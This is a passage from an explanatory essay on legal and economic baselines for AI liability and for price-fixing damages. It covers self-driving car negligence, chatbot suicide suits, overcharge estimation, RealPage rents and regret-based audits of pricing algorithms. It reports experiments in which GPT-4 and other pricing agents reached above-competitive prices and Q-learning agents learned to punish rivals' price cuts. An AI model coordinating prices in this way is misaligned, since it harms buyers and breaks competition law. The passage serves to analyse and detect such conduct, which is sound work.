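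He therefore proposes to judge the computer's act by the standard of a reasonable person, regardless of how carefully anyone designed the computer. To qualify for this standard, the manufacturer must first prove that the computer is safer than people on average. If the manufacturer predicts one death per 200 million miles and the victims show that the real figure is one per 50 million, strict liability applies again.

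Abbott would make the computer the baseline for everyone once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a human driver going 40 mph, and the driver hits the child. If a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott leaves open whether computers themselves should be held to the standard of the customary, the average or the safest technology in the industry. The choice matters because a system that is safer than average can still be much less safe than the safest one.

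Abbott rejects the simpler rule that a reasonable person would let a computer drive. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe as people on ice. A woman driving herself skids on black ice and crashes. Abbott's standard starts the comparison when she reaches the ice, so she is not liable if a computer would also have crashed. The simpler rule starts it when she decides to drive, so she is liable for having driven at all, although she was the safer driver on ice.

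Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that human performance is too low a standard for tasks at which AI can and should do better, but that many fields have too few AI systems to form their own baseline. He would therefore combine the two groups. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same task.

The effect depends on how common AI is. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles, existing AI drivers have 0.5, and a new system has 0.7. When AI drives 10% of the miles, the combined rate is 0.95 and the new system passes. When AI drives 90%, the combined rate is 0.55 and the same system counts as negligent. That gives companies a reason to keep improving their systems. However, the combined rate includes a company's own crashes, so a company whose fleet drives most of the miles is compared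 largely with its own record.

Ayres and Balkin would instead judge the designers and users, because they don't consider the AI programs to be the responsible actors. The law professor Ramakrishnan similarly defends negligence as the main doctrine for large general-purpose models, because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would have used human conduct as the baseline. A developer would have been liable, however careful it had been, when its system did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it. The bill excluded defamation and cases in which the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. Developers could not have argued in their defense that AI has no mental states.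 The approach resembles Weil's call to make companies answer for what their AI agents do.

The bill would also have given developers an absolute defence, even against claims under existing law, if their system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The equivalent defence in an earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied only to strict liability. The 2026 wording would have let a developer that skipped its safety tests defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its system did as well as a careful human. The bill failed in the 2026 session (Castro, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, July 2026).

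The American Law Institute is working on its own answer in *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project announced in 2024 and led by Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. The project covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, privacy or copyright. It is unfinished, and advisers were scheduled to discuss a draft on June 26, 2026, according to the project's meeting notice. The finished principles will guide judges but will not bind them.

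### A fleet that is safer and still at fault

Suppose human drivers in a city would cause 100 deaths a year, and an AI fleet that replaces them causes 50. A careful human driver would have avoided 20 of those 50. The number of families who can recover damages depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Families who recover |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable human, applied to each crash | 20 |
| Combined accident rate of humans and AI | 0, unless other AI fleets are much safer |
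| The developer's own care | Depends on how it designed and tested the system |
| Strict liability for every death the fleet causes | 50 |

A regulator deciding whether to allow the fleet should compare it with the drivers it would replace, including drunk and tired ones. Refusing permission would mean 50 more deaths a year, so the regulator is right to allow the fleet. A court hearing the claim of one of the 20 families compares the fleet's driving in a single crash with that of a careful human, and it is right to order compensation. The two decisions are consistent, because the fleet can be safer than the average driver and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid.

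The company will reply that it saved 50 lives overall. That is a good argument for granting it a licence, but most of the people it saved have no connection to the family suing it. Courts do not excuse a surgeon's careless operation because she has saved many other patients. Nor can the company argue that a human driver might have killed the same person if its fleet did not exist, because under the but-for test the court considers what would have happened if the AI car had still been on the road but had not driven badly.

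A regulator could also choose a stricter baseline, as Britain did when it adopted a standard based on careful human drivers, and a court could choose a looser one. Under one proposal in tort scholarship, a manufacturer would meet its duty to program vehicles safely if testing before sale showed that its fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. This fleet would just meet that threshold, so the 20 families would lose any claim based on how the company had programmed it.

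Abbott worries that liability could keep the safer option off the road. Suppose each death costs $5 million in damages, and human drivers would cause 100 deaths, 40 of them through carelessness, and so owe $200 million. The fleet would kill half as many people but owe $250 million under strict liability for every death, compared with $100 million under the human standard.

The result depends on the figure of 40. Abbott reports that 94% of crashes involve human error. Some of those errors are the victim's, and not all are negligent, but if careless drivers would owe damages for more than 50 of the 100 deaths, the fleet would pay less than those drivers even if it were strictly liable.

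### When a chatbot user dies by suicide

Causation is much harder to establish when the harm results from the victim's own decision. Haykel lists a pending suit that blames Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, for a teenager's suicide. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe courts struggling with terms such as "product", "defect" and "design choices" in such cases. They cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 on whether the family's claims could go ahead, and later refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal. A court deciding whether claims can go ahead assumes that the family's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what caused the death.

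The family must first say what the company did wrong, because the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if only that were different. If the wrong was offering the chatbot to children, the comparison is with a teenager who never used it. If the wrong was failing to respond to talk of suicide, the comparison is with the same teenager using the same chatbot, except that it directs him to help. The company can answer that he was already in distress, or that he would have ignored the message. The family must also show that the wrong is closely enough connected to the death, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to find such a connection when someone takes his own life.

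A legal requirement can make the baseline more definite. Castro reports that Rhode Island now requires companion platforms to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. If a platform had no such protocol, a court could imagine the same conversation with one in place. The family would still need evidence that the protocol would have changed the outcome. Under the new European rules, by contrast, breaking a mandatory safety rule of this kind creates a presumption of defect, and the court may then presume causation if the death is typical of that defect.

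Statistics can help show causation, but the ordinary rule is all or nothing. To recover anything, a claimant must usually show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose researchers find 30 suicides among a chatbot's users, where they would expect 20 among similar people who don't use it. The chatbot then caused about 10 of the 30 deaths, assuming it prevented none. On these figures alone, each family can show only a one-in-three probability that the chatbot caused the death, so all 30 lose. The comparison group must also be similar to the users. If lonely people are more likely to use companion chatbots, loneliness may explain some or all of the extra deaths.

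Some American courts relax this rule through a doctrine called loss of chance, mostly in medical malpractice cases. Suppose a patient had a 40% chance of surviving cancer with a prompt diagnosis, a doctor's delay cut it to 15%, and she died. She would probably have died anyway, so under the ordinary rule her family recovers nothing. Under loss of chance, the injury is the 25 percentage points she lost, so if full damages would be $2 million, her family receives 25% of that, or $500,000.

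That subtraction slightly understates the probability that the delay killed her. Of 100 such patients, 85 die after the delay and 60 would have died with a prompt diagnosis. The delay therefore accounts for 25 of the 85 deaths, or 29%, which would justify damages of about $590,000.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI's causation problems closely resemble those of medical malpractice, and that courts can extend their existing solutions. The comparison is convincing for a triage model that delays a diagnosis, because doctors have survival rates for early and late treatment. It is less convincing for a companion chatbot, because a court would have much weaker evidence of how a different reply would have changed a teenager's chances.

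If courts extended the doctrine to the 30 deaths, each family would receive a third of full damages. The company would pay the equivalent of full damages for 10 deaths, which matches the harm it caused. However, 20 families would receive money for deaths it did not cause, and 10 would receive too little. The doctrine can also overcharge companies if courts apply it only to cases that would fail under the ordinary rule. With 50 deaths where researchers expected 20, the probability of causation is 60%, and all 50 families recover in full under the ordinary rule. To make the company's total payment match the harm, a court would have to reduce those awards to 60% too.

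## Estimating the competitive price

When a buyer claims in court to have paid too much, the overcharge is the actual price minus the estimated competitive price, which is the price to expect if each seller maximised only its own profit. The buyer can prove the actual price with a receipt, but the competitive price must be estimated because nobody ever charged it.

Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, says in its *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) that the main challenge is defining the counterfactual. Compensation covers the victims' actual loss, lost profit and interest. A buyer that resold the goods can claim only the part of the overcharge that it did not pass on to its own customers. Multiplying the overcharge by the number of sales leaves out people who stopped buying because of the price.

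### Five methods applied to one market

The European Commission published a non-binding guide to these estimates in 2013. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages*, it differs little from the draft, *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011). In *The EU draft Damages Action Directive* (2018), the consultancy Oxera, whose research underlies much of the guide, divides its methods into comparisons, financial analysis and models of market structure.

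Suppose all the garages in a city centre start using the same pricing software, and the price of a monthly parking space there rises from $200 to $240. Garages across the river don't use the software, and their price rises from $180 to $198.

| Method | Baseline | Overcharge | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | $200, the old price | $40 | Nothing else changed the price |
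| Comparison market | $198, the price across the river | $42 | Both areas would have had the same price |
| Difference-in-differences | $200 + $18 = $218 | $22 | Both prices would have risen by the same amount |
| Cost plus margin | $170 cost + $45 normal margin = $215 | $25 | The cost and the margin are those of a competitive seller |
| Structural simulation | $212, from a model of drivers' choices | $28 | The model describes demand and competition correctly |

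The before-and-after method needs only the sellers' own prices, but it counts price changes with other causes, such as a rise in property tax, as effects of the software. An economist can use a period after the coordination has stopped as the baseline, but sellers who have grown used to high prices may keep them up for months, which makes the baseline too high and the estimated overcharge too low.

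Comparing the two areas on the same date removes the effect of shared changes such as inflation, but it doesn't account for the centre already being $20 more expensive. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by measuring how much more the price rose in the centre than across the river. The economist must still decide whether the two prices would have risen by the same number of dollars or by the same percentage. The price across the river rose by 10%, and the same percentage rise in the centre would give a baseline of $220 and an overcharge of $20.

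A cost-based estimate doesn't need a second market, but someone has to choose the "normal" margin. Sellers who face little competition also tend to let their costs grow. If a competitive garage would have spent only $160 per space, the baseline should be $205, and the method understates the overcharge by $10.

In a structural simulation, the economist first uses customers' past choices to estimate how many each seller would lose by charging more. The economist then infers the sellers' costs and calculates the prices they would set if each maximised its own profit. This is the only one of the five methods that can estimate prices under conditions that never existed. But an error in the demand model carries through to the costs and then to the final price.

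The estimates range from $20 to $42, although everyone agrees on the data. If the software had no effect on the garages across the river, difference-in-differences would deserve the most weight, because it corrects for both the known $20 gap and the shared rise.

### Rivals who raise their prices too

When a group of sellers raises its prices, some customers go to rivals, who can then charge more as well. Economists call this umbrella pricing. Suppose $8 of the $18 rise across the river happened because drivers left the centre and filled the garages across the river. Without that shift, the price there would have risen by only $10, so the correct baseline for the centre is $210 and the overcharge is $30.

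The contaminated comparison group therefore makes the overcharge in the centre look $8 smaller than it was. The estimate also leaves out the $8 that each driver across the river overpaid, because the method treats their price as normal. Both errors favour the sellers in the centre.

An economist can look for contamination by checking whether prices rose most in the garages nearest the bridge. Using a more distant city avoids the problem, but costs and demand there may have changed for other reasons. The earlier period is also contaminated if the garages were already coordinating by telephone before they bought the software, because the old price of $200 would not have been competitive.

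### What counts as a competitive price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a simulated market that later researchers still use. Two sellers set prices at the same moment, round after round. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is:

q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p is a seller's price and a is the quality of its product, which is 2 for both sellers. The appeal of buying nothing, a₀, is 0. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products are, and as it approaches zero they become perfect substitutes. The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, is 1.

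In the one-shot equilibrium, each seller charges the most profitable price given the other's price, as if the market would open only once. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) puts that price at 1.473. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925. Suppose an investigator sees both sellers charging 1.70.

| Baseline | Price | The observed price of 1.70 is |
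| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal cost | 1 | 70% above |
| One-shot equilibrium with a third identical seller | 1.37 | 24% above |
| One-shot equilibrium with the two actual sellers | 1.473 | 15% above |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 12% below |

Marginal cost is too low a baseline for this market. Sellers would charge it if their products were identical, but here some customers prefer each product, so two sellers who compete as hard as they can still charge 1.473, which is 47% above cost. That price is the right baseline if the two existing sellers coordinated, because competition between them would not have created a third seller. If the wrong was driving a rival out of business, the right baseline is the equilibrium price with three sellers.

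Calvano and colleagues measure profits instead of prices. Their profit-gain index is:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The index measures how far the average profit per seller, π, has risen from the one-shot equilibrium profit, πᴺ, toward the monopoly profit, πᴹ. It is 0 for the competitive outcome and 1 for perfect collusion. At a price of 1.70, each seller earns about 0.304, compared with 0.223 in the equilibrium and 0.337 under monopoly, so the index is 0.71, even though the price is only halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Profit rises quickly at first and levels off near the monopoly price, so the index makes moderate price rises look closer to full collusion than they are.

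The sellers in the experiment were Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and update it by trial and error. They ended with profit gains of 70% to 90%, usually after hundreds of thousands of rounds. They had learned to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war and then return gradually to high prices. In runs where the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish price cuts, the profit gains were small.

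Even a gain of 12% can occur without collusion. The programs could choose from only 15 prices, and rounding the equilibrium price up to the next available one produces a gain of about that size.

A large gain doesn't prove collusion either. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied simple software that estimates demand from a seller's own prices and sales and ignores its rivals. If two sellers using such software happen to raise their prices at about the same time, each loses few customers because the other has become more expensive too. The software then estimates that customers don't care much about price and recommends a further rise. The researchers prove that prices can reach the monopoly level this way, without punishment or communication. An overcharge measured against the one-shot equilibrium may therefore be real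 even if nobody coordinated.

### Language models as sellers

Garra describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of each seller in a similar market. They ran it 21 times with each of two prompts, and each run lasted 300 rounds. In both prompts, they told the model to maximise long-run profit. In the first they also warned it against undermining profitability, and in the second they mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium with both prompts, and some runs with the first prompt ended above the monopoly price.

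Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the equilibrium price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the equilibrium price, so the average overcharge was negative.

The consultancy Keystone ran GPT-4o and o3-mini eight times each, for 3,000 rounds per run, and found no sustained collusion. Prices settled at the one-shot equilibrium. Eight runs per model is a small sample, though each run was ten times as long as those of Fish and colleagues.

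The wording of a prompt and the choice of model can move prices from above the monopoly level to below the competitive level. All the models named here are old, and a regulator who wants to know how a company's agent behaves will have to test that agent with the prompt it actually uses.

Garra also tested remedies. Warning the agents in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the equilibrium. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the equilibrium. Letting a third seller enter at random had the largest effect, but it also lowered the competitive price, so Garra had to calculate a new benchmark for those runs. Comparing their prices with the old benchmark of 1.473 would have overstated how far below the competitive price the agents went.

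### Apartment rents in the United States

In a simulation, the researcher writes the demand formula and so knows the competitive price exactly, but economists have to estimate it for real apartments. Many American landlords use software from RealPage, which settled a federal antitrust suit in November 2025. The software recommends a rent for each apartment, and property managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations.

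Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings used it.

The first comparison was between users of the rent-setting software and non-users in the same city and quality range. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The recession result is good evidence that the software reacts to the market faster than people do. The recovery result does not establish coordination, because fast-reacting software would also raise rents first in a boom.

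Comparing the rents of landlords who coordinate with those of landlords who don't can also miss coordination completely. In a simple model in Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, both groups end up charging the same rent and differ only in their vacancy rates. The comparison would then show no overcharge, even if every tenant in the city were paying too much.

In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster reactions alone would move rent and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggests coordination, although higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also produce it.

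To separate costs from coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim built a structural model of ten cities. In their estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data raised rents together, they would lose only 1.3%. Landlords who coordinate can exploit that difference. The test of their conduct has four steps:

1. Calculate the markup over cost that each landlord would choose alone, and the markup that all users of the same software would choose to maximise their joint profit.
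2. Subtract each markup from the actual rent to find the cost that each theory implies. If an apartment rents for $1,500, a markup of $450 implies a cost of $1,050, while a markup of $475 implies $1,025.
3. Remove the part of the implied cost that the building's own characteristics and occupancy explain.
4. Check whether the rest is related to things that should affect markups but not costs, such as how similar the surrounding buildings are. The better theory leaves less of a relationship.

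For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each of the two main programs, YieldStar and LRO. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

The test identifies the better of two theories but can't show how the high rents came about. Software that misestimates demand, like the kind Baek and colleagues studied, could produce the same markups as a deliberate agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim state in their slides that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

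### Why the estimates are $25, $53 and $70

RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO in December 2017 but kept the two programs separate. If the users of each program coordinated only with each other, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the average markup in 2019 was $24.90 per apartment per month higher than under independent pricing. If all of RealPage's customers had coordinated as one group, they estimate that the difference would have been $53.10.

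The paper, dated 18 February 2026, uses the first figure as its main result, while the slides from six days later use the second. The lower figure has better support for 2019. The test statistic for full coordination among all RealPage customers in 2018 and 2019 was only 1.48, and RealPage kept the two programs' databases separate. The $53 figure is better read as an estimate of what full integration could cost tenants.

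In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the White House, published an estimate of $70 a month for 2023, or about 4% of rent. The *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* describes the shortcut it used. The Council took two elasticities (the percentage of tenants lost when rent rises by 1%) from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper: 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. It assumed that the elasticity for a group of software users falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as the group's share of apartments grows.

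Suppose one program covers 20% of the apartments in a city, and the rent is $1,750.

- The group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22.
- A landlord's most profitable markup is the rent divided by the elasticity. That is $415 here, so the implied cost is $1,335.
- A landlord with the same cost and an elasticity of 4.79 would charge $1,687.
- The overcharge is $63.

The 2026 version of the paper revises the two elasticities to 3.26 and 1.30. With those numbers, the same steps give an overcharge of $106. This would widen the gap between the Council's estimate and the $25, so the gap must come from other differences. The Council used 2023 rents and city-wide averages, and it used a straight line in place of a model of which buildings tenants would actually move to. Those are good reasons to prefer the $25 as an estimate of coordination in 2019, although it is of limited use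 for understanding rents in 2023.

| Estimate | Who coordinates | Per apartment per month | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | Users of each program separately | $25 | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | All RealPage customers | $53 | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Users of each program separately | $70 | $3.8 billion |

The first two totals are the monthly figure multiplied by 12 and by the 4.2 million apartments that use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper gives the first total as about $1.5 billion, but it also gives a monthly total of $105 million, which comes to $1.26 billion a year.

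Both sets of researchers call their figures likely lower bounds, because landlords who don't use the software would also raise their rents when their rivals did. This effect, called umbrella pricing, would make the figures too low, but other errors could make them too high. The Council concedes in its appendix that if landlords would have coordinated without the software, the cost should not be attributed to it.

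### Two objections to the rent baseline

All three estimates use landlords who set rents independently as the baseline, but they do not specify what those landlords know about one another. If landlords pool their data and still compete, rents may change without any collusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to allow for this. They find the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever information each landlord had. If no costs in that range are plausible, explaining the rents would require something more than competition, such as a threat to punish price cuts.

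Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500. Landlords who kept their data private would charge $1,460, and landlords who shared data but competed would charge $1,480. The overcharge is $40 if the sharing was itself unlawful and $20 if it was not. Economists can estimate both amounts, but a court has to decide whether the sharing was unlawful.

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that coordination is worth little to landlords because apartment buildings are nearly full. They report average occupancy of 94.3% in February 2026. A tenant facing a higher rent can't move to a building with no vacancies, so landlords can raise rents somewhat even without coordinating. They also argue that better forecasts lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about demand has less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a richer tenant.

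Two of the four authors, Froeb and Tschantz, disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases but don't name their clients. Doane is affiliated with two economic consultancies. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

The point about capacity is partly right. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, costs rise steeply as a building fills up, but tenants can still switch to buildings that have almost no room. The prediction about forecasts fits the recession, when software users had lower rents and higher occupancy, but not the recovery, when they had higher rents and more vacancies.

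Doane and colleagues also compare an estimated rent increase of about 1.5% with a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins by about 28% in places where two stations competed. However, the rent figure is a percentage of the price, while the petrol figure is a percentage of the margin. In Calder-Wang and Kim's sample, the average rent is $1,431 and an independent markup is roughly $440, so an extra $25 is about 6% of the margin. That is still much less than 28%, but the gap is smaller than in the original comparison. Even a 1.5% rent increase costs tenants more than $1 billion a year.

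### Signs of a weak price baseline

Someone who has to judge a price estimate without rebuilding it can look for these warning signs:

- **The word "competitive" has no model behind it.** The estimate should state how many sellers there are, what they know and what each one maximises.
- **The result depends on the dates.** A study of rents from 2008 to 2010 alone would conclude that the software made apartments cheaper, and a study of 2014 to 2016 alone would conclude the opposite.
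- **The comparison sellers compete for the same customers.** Their prices probably rose as well, and the estimate should say by how much.
- **The actual price serves as the competitive one.** Baek and colleagues treat observed Boston rents as the competitive benchmark in a simulation. That is reasonable for testing how software behaves, but in a damages case it would assume that there was no overcharge.
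- **The inputs come from different years.** The $25 is an estimate for 2019, while the 4.2 million apartments are a count from 2023.
- **The estimate is a "lower bound" against only one kind of error.** A real lower bound would also allow for errors in demand, costs and the assumed form of competition.

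## Auditing a pricing algorithm when the competitive price is unknown

Even a perfect estimate of the overcharge would not normally be enough to win a price-fixing case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Sellers who each decide alone to match their rivals' high prices generally break neither rule.

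Software can produce such prices by accident. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, describes two Amazon booksellers in 2011 who had no agreement but whose programs based their prices on each other's. One set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and by mid-April the sellers were asking millions of dollars for a book.

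Schwartz also discusses a more serious case, the Federal Trade Commission's claim against Amazon over a program called Project Nessie. The Commission alleges that the program predicted when other online shops would follow a price rise, raised prices at those times, and earned Amazon more than $1 billion. It brought the claim under its separate power over "unfair methods of competition" rather than under the Sherman Act, and in September 2024 a judge allowed the claim to proceed.

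### Turner's objection and two replies

The antitrust scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the agreement requirement in 1962. He regarded high, matching prices as a natural outcome in a market with few sellers, where each can easily see what the others charge. A petrol station gains little by cutting its price if the station opposite will match the cut within an hour. Turner saw no effective remedy, because a court would have to order the station to ignore what its rival will do. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made the same point in a 1988 ruling.

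Richard Posner replied that when several firms charge more than the competitive price, they are always colluding, openly or tacitly. According to *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, he wanted courts to detect this from economic evidence and punish it under section 1. In *Monsanto, Matsushita, and "Conscious Parallelism"*, Bunda (2006) finds that the courts have mostly sided with Turner. Since 1984, a plaintiff without direct proof of an agreement has needed evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently, and few such cases reach trial.

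Kaplow (2015), in *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing*, argues that the law should target coordinated price rises directly, whether or not anyone can prove how the sellers communicated. Two gas station owners who coordinate through the prices on their signs are usually within the law, but if they said the same things to each other in a bar, they would have an illegal agreement, even though drivers would pay the same price.

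Kaplow adds that the usual rule, which requires communication between sellers, can treat strong evidence of danger as a defence. Suppose prices look coordinated in two markets, one with ten sellers who give secret discounts and one with two sellers who can see each other's prices. Coordination is easier in the second market and probably does more harm there. But the two sellers can plausibly say they had no need to talk, so the rule may not hold them liable.

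Kaplow replies to Turner that penalties change what is rational. If courts could not punish conduct that was profitable before the penalty, they could not punish pollution or fraud either. Fines would also spare courts from setting prices themselves. His point about penalties is a good answer to the claim that the law cannot require firms to act against their interests, but a court must still establish that coordination raised the price, which brings back the problem of estimating a competitive price. Kaplow would let the court consider price wars, internal documents and the firms' own cost estimates, and he accepts that mistaken verdicts would discourage legitimate conduct.

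### The RealPage settlement and California's AB 325

RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department avoids that problem by regulating what the software does. RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competing landlords' nonpublic data to calculate rents, and that it would train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that aligned rents between competing users. The settlement sets no maximum rent or competitive benchmark, so whether RealPage complies does not depend on how high rents are or whether they fall.

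California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, also regulates conduct, so high rents alone do not violate it. It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes cases under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action.

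### Comparing a seller with itself

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither proof of an agreement nor an estimate of the competitive price. The auditor compares each seller's profit with what the same seller would have earned by systematically replacing its prices, while rivals' prices and customers' preferences stay as they were. The largest possible gain is the seller's swap regret, also called calibrated regret:

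R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of pricing rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and c is the seller's cost per unit. The function xₜ gives the number of units the seller would have sold in that round at a given price. The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as "charge 9 whenever you charged 10, and leave your other prices alone". One permitted rule is to change nothing, so regret is never negative.

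Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 4 sells 10 units at a price of 10 in every round, and would have sold 14 at a price of 9. Its profit is 6 × 10 = 60 per round, but at a price of 9 it would have been 5 × 14 = 70. If no other price would have been more profitable, the seller's regret is 10 per round. An auditor can calculate this without knowing the competitive price.

A simpler test would compare the seller only with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and his co-authors show how a colluding seller can pass that test if it knows something about its customers. In their example, prices are fractions of the most any buyer would pay, and two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. Instead, the second seller charges 0.66. The first charges 0.30 to buyers it knows won't pay more than 0.50 for either product, and 0.66 to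 everyone else.

The first seller then earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it passes the simpler test. If it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 and kept its other prices the same, it would earn about 0.191. Swap regret includes that gain because it allows a different replacement for each price.

### Why low regret counts as competitive

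A seller with no swap regret is making the most profitable response to its rivals' prices, given any information its own prices reveal. If no seller has swap regret, the pattern of prices is a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot market. This is a broader version of the one-shot equilibrium used as a price baseline in the previous section, and it allows sellers' prices to move together. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

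High prices that depend on the threat of a price war usually fail the test, because each seller could gain by undercutting its rivals if their prices stayed fixed. That gain is the seller's regret. A shop that copies a rival's high price fails for the same reason if a small cut would have brought in enough customers. The two booksellers would have failed too, assuming somebody would have bought the book at an ordinary price.

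The audit also partly answers Turner's objection. It holds rivals' prices fixed, which in effect asks each seller to ignore how its rivals will react, and Turner thought a court could not order that. But computer scientists have designed learning algorithms whose swap regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do. A company can comply by installing one, without trying to disregard what it knows about its competitors.

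However, a seller with low regret can still charge high prices. A monopolist that charges the most profitable price has no regret. Similarly, if an auditor treated all the landlords who use one program as a single seller, rents that maximised their joint profit would pass the audit. The auditor therefore has to test each landlord separately, and must first decide who counts as a separate seller.

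Regret is also a poor measure of damages because it is the profit a seller gave up, which can be small even when customers overpay by a lot. A court that wants to compensate buyers still needs to estimate the overcharge.

### The data and the guarantee

The auditor needs four things:

- the price the seller charged in each round
- the quantity it sold at that price
- the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the available prices
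- a range of plausible costs

The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. If the algorithm charges 9 in a random 5% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at 9 as 20 sales and counts the other rounds as zero. Estimates from single rounds are very inaccurate, but the errors average out over many rounds.

In the original audit, a seller must give every available price some chance of selection. With 10 prices and a minimum probability of 1% each, a seller that adapts its algorithm as the paper suggests chooses 10% of its prices at random. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) remove that requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. When a seller never tries a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. If the seller in the example had never charged less than 10, and there were 20 possible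 customers, the auditor would assume that all 20 would have bought at 9. The estimated gain from switching to 9 would then be 5 × 20 − 60 = 40 instead of 10. A seller has to experiment with its prices to avoid such assumptions.

The regulator chooses an acceptable level of regret, r. Given enough data, the audit passes a seller whose regret is at most r and fails a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost, each with a chosen probability such as 95%. A seller whose regret is between r and 2r may get either result. For both thresholds, the 2025 version calculates regret with the pessimistic assumptions about untried prices.

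"Enough data" can be a great deal. The 2025 paper proves that this number of rounds is sufficient:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, α is the permitted chance of error, and π is the smallest probability with which the seller uses any of the prices it tries. With 10 prices, an r equal to 5% of the highest price, a π of 1% and an α of 5%, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. A landlord that priced 10,000 apartments every day would take more than 1,800 years to reach that number, even if each apartment counted as a separate round. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. The researchers recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales, and at present it offers no proven way to audit rents.

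### How an unknown cost lets high prices pass

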